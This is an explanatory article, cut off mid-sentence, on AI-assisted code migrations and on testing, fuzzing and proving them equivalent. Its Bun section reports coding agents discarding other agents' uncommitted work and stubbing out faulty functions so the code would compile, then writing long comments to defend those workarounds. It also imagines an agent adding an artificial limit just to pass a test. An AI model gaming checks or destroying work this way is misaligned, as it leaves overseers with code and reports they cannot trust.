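Companies often lack the tests that a benchmark provides. How far an agent can make up for this depends on what the program does. Cognition (2026), which makes the coding agent Devin, divides COBOL work into two kinds, one of which is batch programs. These run on a schedule, take in structured files and produce reports or settlements. An agent can run the new version on old inputs and keep correcting it until its outputs match those of the original. Cognition estimates that batch programs make up 30% to 50% of COBOL migrations.

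Transactional programs serve customers as they make payments or check balances. Their rules are split between the COBOL code and a database that has been accumulating data for decades, so there may be no safe copy to experiment on and no recorded pairs of input and output. In April 2026 Cognition judged that agents couldn't yet migrate such systems on their own. Cognition sells a migration agent, so it has little reason to exaggerate this limit, although models have improved since.

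*Agentic Method for Deterministic Validation of Legacy Code Migration* (Lingamneni, 2026) describes a way to create the missing tests. The method runs a COBOL program and an AI agent's Java translation of it on ordinary computers. *Mocks* replace the databases and other systems around the programs, and return whatever answers the tester chooses. An agent then searches for mock answers that make the COBOL program take paths it hasn't taken before, and the method compares the two programs' results using fixed rules, not a model's opinion.

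The search eventually stops reaching new code. For example, a COBOL paragraph (a named block of code) might run only if an account is closed, overdrawn and less than a month old, and random inputs will almost never meet all three conditions. An analyser finds the condition that blocks progress so that the agent can look for a way past it. The method can also alter both programs to reach code that no input has reached, in a way meant to keep them comparable.

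Lingamneni tried this on three programs of 430 to 4,114 lines. Two were open source, and the third was an internal company program that resembled one in production. Lingamneni measured *branch coverage*, the share of possible decision outcomes in a program that the tests had tried. An instruction such as `IF BALANCE > 10000` has two branches, one for true and one for false. Coverage was nearly complete for the open-source programs and reached 91.90% for the internal one. In every accepted test, the Java program matched the COBOL.

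This is stronger evidence than a pass rate from whatever tests already existed. But about 8% of the internal program's branches never ran, and the others may have run only with values that don't expose errors. The line that calculates the credit card interest has no branches, so a single test with a balance of $100.30 would cover it fully and still miss the lost cent. The mocks also limit the evidence, because a real database may return something they don't imitate. And 4,114 lines is small for a bank, whose systems may contain many such programs that pass files to each other every night.

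## Bun's move from Zig to Rust

In May 2026 Jarred Sumner used Claude to translate Bun, a program about 130 times that size, from Zig to Rust in 11 days. Bun is a JavaScript *runtime*, which runs JavaScript code outside a web browser. It also installs packages, runs tests and bundles source files, and it gets more than 22 million downloads a month. Sumner wrote the first version by hand in Zig, a language in which programmers manage memory themselves, as in C. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) describes the port in unusual detail, including what went wrong.

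Anthropic bought Bun in December 2025, and Sumner now works there. A pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 did much of the port, and the company's coding agent, Claude Code, runs on Bun. Anthropic therefore had an interest in the port looking like a success. Outsiders have confirmed some of the results, but most of the figures come from Sumner.

Memory bugs prompted the port. The Zig version sometimes used memory after releasing it, released it twice or never released it. Many of the bugs arose where Zig code interacted with the JavaScript engine, which releases memory automatically. In Zig, a programmer has to write a clean-up instruction wherever one might be needed. Rust can clean up automatically when a value goes out of use, and its compiler rejects most code that would use the value afterwards. Sumner estimates that a port by hand would have taken three engineers about a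 year, with no new features or bug fixes in the meantime, and says the team would never have done it.

### How the port worked

Bun had 535,496 lines of Zig, excluding comments, in 1,448 files. Sumner decided to translate all of it at once and keep its structure, so that the Rust would look like a transpiler's output. The team could then recognise its own code, compare the two versions side by side and make the Rust more idiomatic later. Keeping the structure took away much of the extra freedom an LLM has compared with a transpiler, which removed many chances to change what the program does.

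The agents had two documents to guide the translation. Sumner spent about three hours discussing with Claude how to express Zig's patterns in Rust, and Claude wrote the results into a porting guide, `PORTING.md`. The other document, `LIFETIMES.tsv`, listed proposed *lifetimes*. In Rust, a lifetime is the part of a program during which a reference to some memory stays valid. Zig code has no lifetime annotations, so agents proposed lifetimes by tracing how the program used each field of each data structure. Because the agents shared instructions, they were less likely to translate the same construction differently.

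After a trial on three files, the work went through four stages, with up to 64 copies of Claude running at once:

1. Agents wrote a Rust file for every Zig file, at up to 1,300 lines a minute. None of it worked yet.
2. They fixed about 16,000 compile errors.
3. They got basic commands such as `bun --version` to run.
4. They fixed failing tests, first on one machine and then on all six supported platforms.

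At first, some agents disrupted others' work by running commands that set aside or discarded uncommitted changes in a shared folder. Later, when the task was to make the code compile, agents replaced some faulty functions with empty ones and wrote long comments defending their workarounds. Sumner told the reviewing agents to reject any workaround that needed a paragraph to justify it, and the problem stopped within hours. Changing the instructions made more sense than correcting the code by hand, because agents with the same instructions would have repeated the fault.

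### Adversarial review

In *adversarial review*, a second copy of the model looks for reasons new code is wrong, without seeing how the first copy arrived at it. For each piece of work on Bun, one agent wrote the code, at least two reviewed it and another applied the corrections. Sumner separated the roles because he thinks authors, human or AI, are biased towards getting their own code accepted.

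One fault that a reviewer caught was in code that closes a pipe, a channel between Bun and another program. In shortened form:

```
StdioResult::Buffer(mut pipe) => {
    pipe.close(on_pipe_close)
}
```

Here `close` passes the pipe to libuv, a C library, which closes it a moment later. But Rust frees `pipe` as soon as the block ends, so libuv keeps using freed memory and `on_pipe_close` then frees it again. The code compiled because Rust's compiler can't check what a C library does with memory. The fix, `Box::leak(pipe)`, stops Rust from freeing the pipe automatically. Automatic clean-up was a main reason for the port, but here it caused the kind of bug the port was meant to remove.

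The published examples show that the reviewers caught real faults, but not what share of all the faults they caught. The writer and reviewers were copies of the same model, so they may well have overlooked the same faults. Even three models from different companies all missed the overflow in the one-line C function. A separate context keeps the writer's reasoning from influencing the reviewers, but it doesn't give them knowledge that the model lacks.

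### The test suite

Bun's developers had written its tests in TypeScript, so the same tests could run against both the Zig and Rust versions. A project with tests in its old language would have to translate them too, and a mistake in a translated test could hide a mistake in the program.

| Platform | Tests | Individual checks |
|---|---|---|
| Linux (Debian 13) | 60,624 | 1,386,826 |
| macOS 14 | 58,850 | 1,259,953 |
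| Windows 2019 | 57,337 | 1,007,544 |

In the first full runs, 972 test files had failures. Two days later, 23 still did. Sumner merged the port on 14 May, once all tests passed on all platforms. The team hadn't skipped or deleted any tests, and Sumner checked by hand that they were running.

This looks far better than Claude Fable 5's results on Vals AI's benchmark, where it reproduced very few command-line programs exactly. But the benchmark's tests were hidden, whereas the agents working on Bun could run the tests, read the errors and try again until everything passed. An engineer also supervised them, and their work cost about $165,000 at Anthropic's list prices, compared with $112 per task on the benchmark. Passing visible tests is weaker evidence than passing hidden ones, though the people who then tried the preview version provided some of the checking that hidden tests would have.

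### Four regressions

By July the team knew of 19 regressions and had fixed them all. Most came from code that is "syntactically identical in both languages but semantically different", as Sumner puts it. The post explains four of the regressions.

**An assertion.** An assertion checks something that the programmer believes must be true. This one also did some work. In shortened form:

```
// Zig
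assert(try graph.insertStale(file) == expected);

// Rust
debug_assert!(graph.insert_stale(file)? == expected);
```

The function adds a file to a list and returns its position, which the assertion compares with the expected one. Zig's `assert` is an ordinary function, so the program always works out its argument first. Rust's `debug_assert!` disappears from release builds, the versions that users get, along with everything inside the brackets. Release builds therefore never added the file. For some React projects this broke hot reloading, which updates a page in the browser as the developer edits the code. Debug builds worked, so tests on a debug build would not have revealed the fault. A safe translation does the work first and then checks the result:

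```
let position = graph.insert_stale(file)?;
debug_assert!(position == expected);
```

**An odd number of bytes.** UTF-16 text uses two bytes, or sometimes four, for each character, so a valid text has an even number of bytes. Given five bytes, the Zig version divided by 2, dropped the fraction and read two pairs, ignoring the last byte. The Rust library function that replaced this code *panics* on an odd length, which means that it stops with an error. A damaged text that used to come back minus its last byte now stopped the whole process. The correction cuts the input to an even length first:

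```
&buf[..buf.len() & !1]
```

The expression `& !1` sets the last binary digit to 0, which turns 5 into 4. Stopping on damaged input can be the better design, but the old behaviour was well defined and programs could depend on it.

**A placeholder.** Bun keeps long file names in a list, and when the list is full it puts further names into overflow blocks. Each block had room for 2,048 names in Zig. The Rust version had a stand-in value of 64, with a comment saying that a later phase would supply the real number, and the later phase never did. Both limits that Sumner gives fit a main list of 8,192 names and 4,095 overflow blocks:

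8,192 + 4,095 × 2,048 = 8,394,752

8,192 + 4,095 × 64 = 270,272

Real projects exceeded the lower limit and then hit a second bug, which the agents had faithfully copied from the Zig code. The program tried to use one block too many. On macOS and Linux, the team had compiled the Zig version without bounds checks, so it would have written past the end of the list. Rust keeps these checks in release builds, so the new version panicked instead. A panic is safer, but with the correct block size almost nobody would have encountered either outcome.

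Bun's messages contain markers such as `<r>`, which resets the text colour. The template `<r>{}<r>` prints a value between two resets. Zig converts the markers during compilation, before the program inserts the value. The Rust function instead searched the finished text for markers, including the value. In one command, the value was a package name formatted as a link, which ends with a backslash. Because this backslash came directly before the second `<r>`, the function interpreted the backslash as meaning that `<r>` was not a marker. It removed the backslash and printed the letter, so the package `oxfmt` appeared as `oxfmtr`. The team fixed this with a Rust macro, which can process the template during compilation.

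The assertion and the colour markers are similar to `-7 % 2` in C and Python, because in each case a familiar line of code behaves differently in the new language. Rust's compiler accepted both lines because they are valid Rust. The placeholder is a different kind of mistake. Knowing the languages would not have prevented it, but a search for unfinished work probably would have.

### One known regression per 28,000 lines

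The rate of known regressions is easy to calculate:

535,496 lines / 19 regressions ≈ 28,200 lines per regression

That rate is low for a translation that nobody read in full, but it includes only faults that got past the tests and that someone noticed within eight weeks of the merge and before the first stable release. Rarely used features may contain others. A misprinted package name also counts the same as a crash, and the rate doesn't reflect how many users each fault affected.

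Sumner also lists 128 bugs that occur in the last Zig version but not in the Rust one. These are also differences from the original, so a strict test of semantic equivalence would count them against the translation. One bug leaked about 3 MB of memory each time a program used Bun to bundle a project. After 2,000 bundling runs, the Zig version held 6,745 MB of memory and the Rust version held 609 MB.

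The team kept working on the code after the merge and improved its tools for finding leaks, so some of the 128 fixes probably had little to do with the change of language. Subtracting 19 from 128 therefore doesn't give the port's net benefit. The language did matter for the bundling leak, which the team had tried to fix in Zig. They never merged that attempt, partly because they couldn't be confident it was right without automatic clean-up.

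One test failed because the Rust version could parse input that the Zig version could not. The test gave Bun's parser for TOML, a format for settings files, a text with 25,000 levels of nesting and checked that the parser reported an error. The parser uses some of the *stack*, a limited area of memory, for each level. The Zig version ran out of stack and reported an error, but the Rust version used less stack per level and read the whole text.

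The translation failed the test, even though deep nesting still didn't crash Bun, which was what the developers had written the test to check. An agent told only to make every test pass might have added an artificial limit to bring the error back. Someone has to decide whether the original limit was intended or a side effect of how much memory the program used.

### What the critics say

The most serious objection comes from Andrew Kelley, who created Zig and, like Sumner, has a stake in the argument. In *My Thoughts on the Bun Rust Rewrite* (2026), he asks why the Zig version had so many bugs if the tests were good enough to catch everything, and why anyone should trust the same tests with a million lines of unreviewed code.

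This is a good objection to any claim that the new code has no faults, and the 19 regressions support it. But a test suite that misses old bugs can still be good at showing that existing features work as before, which is most of what a port needs. Many of Bun's old bugs, though, appeared only with unusual timing or while the program was already handling an error. The tests are least informative about those situations, so new faults are most likely to survive there too.

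Two agents reviewed every line and Sumner read much of the Rust alongside the Zig, so "unreviewed" is too strong. But no person read everything. The merge added 1,009,272 lines, which would take about 1,400 hours to read at five seconds a line. AkitaOnRails' *The Bun in Rust Response Andrew Kelly Should Have Written* (2026) defends the port and stresses that Sumner followed a procedure rather than relying on a single prompt. The procedure is the best argument for the result, but it can't replace evidence about the parts that neither people nor tests examined.

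Kelley also doubts that the improvements needed Rust. Sumner reports that Bun became 2% to 5% faster and credits optimisation across language boundaries, which Kelley says Zig had supported all along. Sumner also says that the team tested the Zig version around the clock with generated inputs, but Kelley says the team told Zig's developers that it did no such testing. After the merge, Sumner's team began to test every parser this way, and 100 billion runs led to about 15 proposed fixes. The tool looks for faults in the new parsers and doesn't compare their results with the old ones, so it may miss a parser that runs without a fault but returns the wrong result.

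In July about 4% of Bun's Rust was inside `unsafe` blocks, roughly 27,000 of 780,000 lines. Most of the blocks were a single line, such as a call into a C library, and Bun will always need some because it contains a JavaScript engine written in C++. The percentage alone doesn't show how safe the program is, because one wrong unsafe line can break the guarantees for safe code elsewhere. The blog wiggels-dev gives the example of a function called `PathString::init`, which incorrectly marked a piece of text as lasting for as long as the program ran. Safe code could then use the text after the program had freed it, without a compiler error.

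The compiler now checks most of Bun's code for memory safety and checked none of it in this way before the port. Piirainen, a long-time Bun user, therefore goes too far in *Bun 1.4 Rust rewrite is not looking good* by taking the number of unsafe blocks as a sign that the port didn't deliver the promised memory safety. Piirainen makes a better point about maintenance. In one month of summer 2026, a bot called robobun made about 15,800 commits (recorded changes) to Bun and Sumner made 790, while more than 5,000 proposed changes were waiting. People can't read code at that rate, so the team now depends on automated review for ordinary changes as well as for the port.

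The $165,000, about 31 cents per line of Zig, is also less than the full cost. It covers only the model's use before the merge, not Sumner's time, 11 later rounds of security review or three months of further work before the stable release. Nobody has tested Piirainen's suggested alternative of spending the same effort, including AI, on the Zig code.

### What users have reported since July

Claude Code had contained the Rust version of Bun since 17 June, and according to Sumner, "barely anyone noticed". Willison (2026), a programmer who writes about AI, looked inside an installed copy in July and found version number 1.4.0, while the latest public release was 1.3.14. The port was therefore in wide use before its stable release, though Claude Code uses only some of Bun's features.

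Prisma, a database company, was another early user. On the old version, a program that woke from standby could wait forever for a database connection, because Bun still counted dead connections as live. Alexey Orlenko of Prisma tested the Rust version for this fault and for memory leaks, and Sumner quotes him as saying that it "handled them perfectly". Rust's compiler doesn't detect a wrong connection count, so someone probably fixed this fault separately.

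The stable release came out on 20 August, after several missed dates. According to *Bun 1.4* (jarred, ciro and colleagues, 2026), it fixed over 2,900 issues since version 1.3.0, including work from before the port. *Bun v1.4.1* (2026) followed in September with 202 fixes and *Bun v1.4.3* (2026) in October with 166. These totals don't separate regressions from faults that the Zig version already had, so they can't be used to update the figure of 19.

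The upgrade did break some programs. In November, エンジニアノート's *【JS・フロントエンド】Bun 1.3→1.4 移行ログ* (2026), a log on a Japanese programming blog, listed four problems in moving existing projects to version 1.4.4, all solved with small edits. The `writeHeader` method was gone, a text type no longer had its memory address, and the parser for settings files was stricter. Reading from a paused data stream now returned one piece of the data instead of all of it.

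At least some of these changes look deliberate, and the blog refers readers to Bun's list of breaking changes. Whether a change was deliberate or a translation error makes little difference to someone whose program it broke. The change to streams causes the most trouble, because a program can receive half of its data without an error message. Because Bun 1.4 combined the port with new features and changed rules, users can't easily tell which caused a problem.

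Other companies switched without reporting trouble. Trigger.dev, which runs background jobs for other firms, moved both its own code and its customers' code to Bun 1.4.4 at the end of October (Allam, 2026, *The Bun runtime, now even bunnier*).

### GitHub's Copilot runtime

GitHub ported a program of similar size in the same year, but did it gradually instead of all at once. The program runs the agent in Copilot, GitHub's coding assistant. Toub (2026), in *Migrating the GitHub Copilot runtime to Rust, using Copilot*, says that a rewrite of this size was too expensive before agents. InfoQ's *Github Migrates Copilot Runtime to Rust with AI-Assisted Rewrite* (2026) reports that the team replaced the TypeScript in steps, using an interface called N-API to let old and new parts work together. People reviewed the changes, and GitHub kept releasing new versions throughout. The cost in the table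 is the figure reported in headlines, according to Jovanović (2026), in *GitHub Copilot Runtime Rust Migration*.

| | Bun | Copilot runtime |
|---|---|---|
| Translation | Zig to Rust | TypeScript to Rust |
| Size | 535,496 lines of Zig | Over 800,000 lines of Rust |
| Method | One merge | 128 pull requests (sets of changes for review) |
| Time | 11 days to the merge, 109 to the stable release | About 14.5 weeks (102 days) |
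| AI cost | About $165,000 before the merge | $120,000 |

The two ports took about the same time if Bun's is counted up to its stable release, although Bun's team also added many features in that period. Sumner had rejected a gradual port because it needs temporary code to connect the old and new parts. GitHub ported gradually anyway, so when something broke, its engineers could look for the cause in the latest set of changes instead of in a million new lines. If the Rust was spread evenly, each set still contained about 6,250 lines, more than most people can review carefully in a day.

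## Google's giflib and other ports checked by running both programs

Bun's tests covered only the situations its developers had thought of. A team that can still run the old program can test more situations with differential testing, which doesn't require working out the expected outputs in advance. When software generates the inputs, this is called *differential fuzzing*.

### How differential fuzzing works

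Ordinary fuzzing feeds unusual inputs to a single program and watches for crashes. Differential fuzzing also catches silent errors, since a wrong result differs from the old program's result. For an LLM translation, the loop has five steps:

1. The fuzzer makes an input, usually by changing a few bytes of an earlier one.
2. It runs both programs on that input.
3. It compares their outputs and any errors they raise.
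4. If the input made a program run code that no earlier input had reached, the fuzzer keeps it as a starting point for more inputs.
5. If the programs disagree, the fuzzer returns the input and both results to the model, which corrects the translation, and the loop starts again.

The fourth step lets a fuzzer get past the first few lines of a program. For example, every GIF image file begins with the letters "GIF", which three random bytes match about once in 16.8 million attempts (256³). If the program checks one letter at a time, an input that begins with G runs slightly more code than the others, so the fuzzer keeps it and varies the rest. Each letter then takes a few hundred attempts, and starting from real GIF files is even faster.

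Random inputs reveal some translation errors almost immediately. If a model turns C's `a / b` into Python's `a // b`, about half of random pairs of numbers give different results, because in those pairs exactly one number is negative. The error in the function that adds one to a number is much harder to find, since the C and Python versions differ at only one of about 4.3 billion inputs. Many fuzzers therefore deliberately try the largest and smallest possible values.

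### Passing data between two languages

A GIF decoder reads plain bytes, so a fuzzer can give the same file to both versions. A function in the middle of a program may instead take lists or whole data structures, which Go and Rust store differently in memory. Eniser, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Translating Real-World Code with LLMs*, got round this with JSON, a text format for data that most languages can read and write. One of their examples is a Go function that marks an item in a list. In shortened form, an input and the correct result look like this:

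```
before: {"s": [false, false, false], "i": 2}
after:  {"s": [false, false, true],  "i": 2}
```

The fuzzer creates the first state in Rust and runs the Rust function on it. It also writes the state out as JSON, from which the Go program builds its own version, runs the original function and sends the result back as JSON. Comparing the whole state, and not only the value that a function returns, catches changes that the function makes to other data. If M converts the source program's values into the translation's and M′ converts them back, the translation T matches the source S when

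S(x) = M′(T(M(x))) for every permitted input x.

The researchers took 408 pieces of C and Go code from seven open-source projects and had five LLMs translate them into Rust. They accepted a translation if five minutes of fuzzing found no difference in behavior between it and the original.

| Model | Accepted translations |
|---|---|
| Claude 2 | 47.7% |
| Claude 3 | 43.9% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 36.9% |
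| Gemini Pro | 33.8% |
| Mixtral | 21.0% |

These models are long out of date, but the causes of failure show a lasting difficulty with the method. Only 7.0% of failures were translations that didn't compile, and the fuzzer found a mismatch in 40.3%. In the other 52.6%, the software couldn't convert the data to or from JSON, so it's unknown whether the translation was correct. If all of those translations, about a third of all attempts, were correct, the average success rate was about 70% instead of 37%.

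There were also errors in the other direction, because five minutes of fuzzing can miss a fault. On average the inputs ran 97% of the lines in a piece of code, but running a line once doesn't show that it is always right, as with the COBOL interest calculation. The researchers also left out code that used files, networks or several tasks at once, because their fuzzer couldn't handle it.

Eniser and colleagues tried four ways of asking a model for another translation after a failed one, and the best raised the success rate by only 6 to 8 percentage points for the strongest models. Repeating the original request worked better than showing the model the failing inputs and asking it to repair its code. The researchers suggest that random inputs are often long and strange, so they are little help in finding the cause of the error. A fuzzer can reduce this problem by shrinking a failing input,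 for instance by deleting parts of a 2,000-byte file as long as the two programs' outputs still differ.

Other researchers have had more success with repair. In *SafeTrans*, repeated repair raised GPT-4o's success rate at translating C into Rust from 54% to 80%, although plain restarts might have achieved some of that gain. Today's agents can also run the code and investigate a mismatch, so they probably make better use of a failing input than the models of 2024 did.

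### Google's replacement for giflib

In September 2026 Google published *Scaling Memory Safety*, its account of using AI to rewrite giflib, a C library for GIF images, in Rust. According to the GIFLIB project, the library has been in use since 1989 and is now in browsers, phones, game consoles and probably cash machines. The project asks people not to redesign the library because so many applications depend on it. The code is also risky because it reads files made by strangers.

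The port's details come from 何 (2026), in *谷歌Gemini AI助C程式碼移植Rust 意外揪出零日漏洞*, a Taiwanese news report. Two Google engineers, Bastian Kersting and Max Hils, gave about 3,000 lines of C to Gemini and asked for Rust. They kept the original names in the library's interface so that existing C code could still call it. They then compared the two versions in two ways:

- They decoded more than 30 million real GIF files and required the images to match bit for bit.
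- They ran a fuzzer for six days, with 200 million runs, or about 390 a second.

The fuzzing exposed two faults in the C original. The code mishandled an unusual case while decompressing image data, and an earlier patch to giflib had introduced a write past the end of a block of memory. A mismatch therefore doesn't show which program is wrong, and someone has to investigate it before asking a model to "fix" the translation. Comparing outputs may also miss an out-of-bounds write, because the write may leave the picture intact. Fuzzers often run C code with a memory checker that stops the program at the first invalid access.

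Outside researchers later reported the same memory fault, and INCIBE's *CVE-2026-26740* (2026), an entry in a Spanish catalogue of security vulnerabilities, rates its severity 8.2 out of 10. The fault affected anyone still using version 5.2.2 of the C library, but not Google, which had already switched its own systems to the Rust version.

People had fuzzed giflib long before this. *giflib proto fuzzer* (2019) describes a small test program that decoded generated GIFs and found three faults, including a division by zero. Its developers submitted it to OSS-Fuzz, Google's free fuzzing service for open-source software. But the memory fault of 2026 is in a function for writing GIFs, which a test that only decodes them would not call, however long it ran.

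The Rust decoder ran about as fast as the C one. Google had run the C decoder in a *sandbox*, an isolated process with few permissions, to limit the damage if a malicious image took control. 何 reports that Google removed these sandboxes after the port, which shortened the longest delays. This is a reasonable trade if the Rust code is as safe as Google believes, but a sandbox also limits the damage from vulnerabilities that Rust's compiler doesn't catch. Sergei G (2026), in *rust-in-peace*, describes an AI-assisted search for such vulnerabilities in Rust projects, including Rust components of the Chromium browser.

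The engineers had to correct code in Gemini's first version that decides which part of the program owns a piece of memory and how long references to it stay valid, especially where Rust and C call each other. Rust's compiler can't fully check code at that boundary, so the programmer has to make sure it is correct, as with the pipe in Bun. InfoQ's *Google Rewrites Critical C Dependencies to Rust Using AI and Differential Fuzzing* (2026) concludes that AI translations need continuing human oversight.

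Few programs suit this kind of check as well as giflib, which has four advantages that a bank's transaction system lacks. It is less than 1% of the size of Bun, it turns a file into an image without depending on the time or the network, each valid file should give exactly one image, and Google had millions of real files to try.

### Two ports of the Zopfli compressor

Some programs have more than one acceptable output for the same input. Zopfli, a compression program from Google, spends a long time making files especially small, in a format that ordinary software can unpack. *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Fuzzing for Porting Programs* (2025) describes an LLM-assisted port of Zopfli from C to Rust whose output matched the C version's exactly on every input tested. Syzygy, an earlier project that used LLMs to translate C into Rust, reportedly produced a version of Zopfli that compressed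 files correctly but whose output was not identical to the C version's.

A toy compressor shows how both can work. It replaces repeated letters with a number and one letter:

| Original | Compressed | Unpacked |
|---|---|---|
| AAAAAB | 5A1B | AAAAAB |
| AAAAAB | 3A2A1B | AAAAAB |

Both compressed versions give back the original text, but the second is longer. Whether a port is wrong to write the second version depends on who uses it. Someone who only wants to unpack the file will never notice. A website owner who chose Zopfli for its small files could reasonably complain if the new ones are larger. A company that publishes a checksum of each compressed file needs the same bytes every time, because its customers' software will reject any file whose checksum has changed.

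Syzygy's port isn't equivalent to the C program in the compiler sense if the compressed bytes are observable. It may still be a correct implementation of the file format, which allows many compressed versions of the same data. Syzygy's developers would be wrong to promise the company with the checksums a drop-in replacement, but they could fairly offer one to most other users.

Identical output also makes a port easier to test, since every differing byte needs an explanation. If the bytes may differ, the natural check is that unpacking the compressed file returns the original:

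unpack(T(x)) = x

A program that doesn't compress at all can pass this check, because Zopfli's format lets a file contain uncompressed data. The testers would also need to compare file sizes and decide how much larger a file can be before it counts as a fault.

The 2025 port reproduced the C program's output exactly, but the Rust isn't very idiomatic because the author kept the C interfaces throughout to compare the two versions at each step. The model also needed a lot of guidance, and the author tried several methods before writing a small agent program for the job.

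Programmers sometimes choose exact output even when no AI is involved. ImageOptim's *gifski 1.13.0* describes how the developer of an image tool rewrote its GIF compressor from C into Rust by hand and deliberately copied an integer overflow bug. The two versions produced output that was identical to the last bit, so their speeds could be compared fairly, and they were equally fast. Copying a known bug also lets a team compare the programs without a list of exceptions. The team can then fix the bug as a separate change, and if something breaks, it will know whether the port or the fix caused the problem.

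### Mistral's Fortran simulator

Calculations with fractions make exact comparison harder. *Modernizing complex legacy code with AI agents*, published by the French AI company Mistral in September 2026, describes moving 40,000 lines of Fortran 77 to C++ for a European energy operator. The program, which simulates an underground reservoir, had no tests, and its documentation was scattered across old PDFs and code comments.

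Before translating anything, Mistral built a *parity harness*, software that checks whether two programs agree. Agents added instructions to the Fortran program to save its data at chosen points, called checkpoints, and the C++ tests loaded the same data. The operator's engineers picked the intermediate results that mattered most. In one run the Fortran program calculated a gas density of 42.71834, and the C++ module had to produce the same value.

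Mistral calls this standard "numerical equality". In practice, rounding can make two correct programs disagree in the last digits, so such checks usually allow a small *tolerance*. With a relative tolerance ε, a translated result t matches the source's result s if

|t − s| ≤ ε × |s|

If ε is one millionth, the gas density may differ by about 0.00004. Choosing ε takes some judgement, because a test with a very small ε rejects harmless rounding, while one with a larger ε can miss real mistakes. For example, if the Fortran uses 3.14159265 for π and an agent shortens it to 3.14159, the relative difference is about 0.8 millionths, so a test with a tolerance of one millionth accepts it.

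Small differences can also grow over thousands of simulated time steps, until two correct programs give very different results. Checkpoints help because each C++ module can start from data the Fortran program saved. Rounding in earlier modules then doesn't affect the comparison, so the tolerance can stay small.

An example that Mistral published to illustrate the two coding styles also shows a difference that checkpoints can miss. Both versions calculate gas density from a table. These are the lines that matter:

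```
! Fortran, in a loop over every cell IC
RHOG(IC) = ROG(IV) + DROG(IV)*(P(IC)-PTAB(IV))

// C++, which runs once for each cell
size_t i = lookup(gas.pressure, pressure);
```

The Fortran loop uses the same table row, `IV`, for every cell of the reservoir, while the C++ looks up a row for each cell's pressure. Suppose the first row gives a density of 80 at a pressure of 100, rising by 0.8 per unit of pressure, and the second gives 160 at 200, rising by 0.7. If `IV` points to the first row, the results are:

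| Pressure in the cell | Fortran | C++ |
|---|---|---|
| 150 | 80 + 0.8 × 50 = 120 | 120 |
| 250 | 80 + 0.8 × 150 = 200 | 160 + 0.7 × 50 = 195 |

The two programs would match exactly at a checkpoint where every pressure is between 100 and 200. The example is simplified, so the finished simulator may not contain this difference, and the C++ result may be more accurate. But the harness can compare the programs only under the conditions someone chose to simulate.

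The new code can also produce matching numbers without being any better to work with. Mistral first gave each Fortran subroutine to an agent working alone. After a week the C++ worked, but it looked like Fortran in a different syntax, with the same global data and jumps around the code. A second attempt, with separate agents for planning, coding, testing and review, produced better code but stalled on difficult bugs. In the third, a person ran the agents module by module and stepped in when they got stuck.

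### Anthropic's Messages API

Requests to a service that runs all day can be used as test inputs. *Anthropic’s Rust Rewrite Shows Where the Real Work in AI-Driven Migrations Lives* (Smith, 2026) reports that Anthropic moved its Messages API, which other companies' programs use to send requests to Claude, from Python to Rust and made it significantly faster. Smith's main point is that writing code with AI is getting easier but proving that it works is not, so teams should invest in checking the new version in production, with real customers' traffic.

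One common way to do this is *shadow testing*. The old version answers each request while the new one receives a copy. Software compares the two answers and discards the new version's, so customers don't see its mistakes. Afterwards, a team often sends a small share of customers to the new version and switches them back if errors increase.

Shadow testing is harder for a service like the Messages API than for an image decoder. Claude can answer the same question in different words, so calling the model twice would produce constant false alarms. The testers would have to record one answer and pass it through both versions. The shadow copy must also have no side effects, or it might charge the customer twice. Even then, the Python version might send `{"a": 1, "b": 2}` where the Rust version sends `{"b": 2, "a": 1}`. Most programs treat these as the same data, but one that calculates a checksum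 from the text would get different results, which raises the same question as Zopfli.

### What a clean run proves

The number of inputs tried sets a limit on how often a translation is likely to fail. Suppose the two programs disagree on a share p of all inputs. If a tester draws N inputs at random, the probability of seeing no mismatch is (1 − p)ᴺ. The largest p that still has a 5% chance of producing a clean run satisfies

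(1 − p)ᴺ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives N × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so

p ≈ 3 / N

After N inputs without a mismatch, a tester can say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 3/N. If the true rate were higher, a run with no mismatches would happen less than 5% of the time.

| Inputs without a mismatch | Failure rate is probably below |
|---|---|
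| 300 | 1 in 100 |
| 3,000 | 1 in 1,000 |
| 3 million | 1 in 1 million |
| 30 million | 1 in 10 million |

The last row applies to Google's test on real GIFs if the final Rust version matched on all of them. This is a strong result, though a service that decodes a billion GIFs a day could still decode 100 incorrectly each day. The limit holds only if the test files were a random sample of the files the service will receive. If the collection held ten copies of every image, it contained only 3 million separate tests, and the limit rises to one in a million.

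The 200 million fuzzing runs don't give a limit of this kind. A fuzzer builds new inputs from earlier ones and favours those that reach new code, so its inputs are neither independent nor typical of what people upload. These inputs are more likely to expose a rare fault, but they can't show how often users will encounter one.

The failure rate on ordinary inputs matters much less for security, because attackers choose their inputs, and only a proof covers every input. A test on 30 million random numbers would have only a 0.7% chance of including 2,147,483,647, the one value at which the C and Python increment functions differ. The tester could honestly report a failure rate below one in 10 million, but an attacker could enter that value on the first attempt.

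Fuzzing also misses faults that other methods find. In *Fuzzers vs. AI*, Groß (2026) compared two tools that Google uses to look for security holes in V8, Chrome's JavaScript engine. Over six months, a fuzzer found 37 and an LLM-based system found 45, but only 25% of the holes were the same. This comparison tends to underestimate the overlap, which was about 60% in separate experiments. Even at 60%, there are many holes that only one of the tools could find, and Groß recommends using both. These were faults in one program, not differences between two, but a team checking a port could similarly have a model read both versions and suggest inputs on which they might disagree. The team could then run both programs on those inputs to see whether the model was right.

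## Proving that a Rust translation matches its C source

A proof can cover every input, including the one value at which the C and Python increment functions differ. In November 2026 Kim and colleagues presented R2C2, a tool in which AI agents write such proofs for translations from C into Rust. Each proof shows that the Rust program refines the C program, meaning that it does only what the C program allows. R2C2 proved 486 of 519 small translations correct.

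### Compiling both programs into one language

Comparing two programs mathematically requires an exact definition of what each one does, and both definitions have to use the same terms. Such definitions exist for C and for Rust, but different people wrote them for different purposes, and they model numbers and memory differently. R2C2 avoids this problem by first compiling the C program with Clang and the Rust program with rustc, the standard Rust compiler. Both compilers can produce LLVM IR, a low-level language between source code and machine code, so R2C2 needs a definition of only that language.

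The compiled programs still store data differently. A C function typically receives a list as a pointer to the first element and a separate length. A Rust `Vec`, a list that can grow, is a 24-byte record containing a capacity, a pointer and a length. R2C2 relates the two through what they both represent, here a list of numbers. The researchers call this a *common abstraction*, and R2C2 has five: lists, strings, records, tables and files.

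A short driver program surrounds each function. It takes an input such as the list 3, 1, 3, stores it in the form that the language uses, and runs the function. It then reads back the return value and any data that the caller could see. The theorem to prove is that the Rust side can produce only those records of inputs and results that the C side can also produce:

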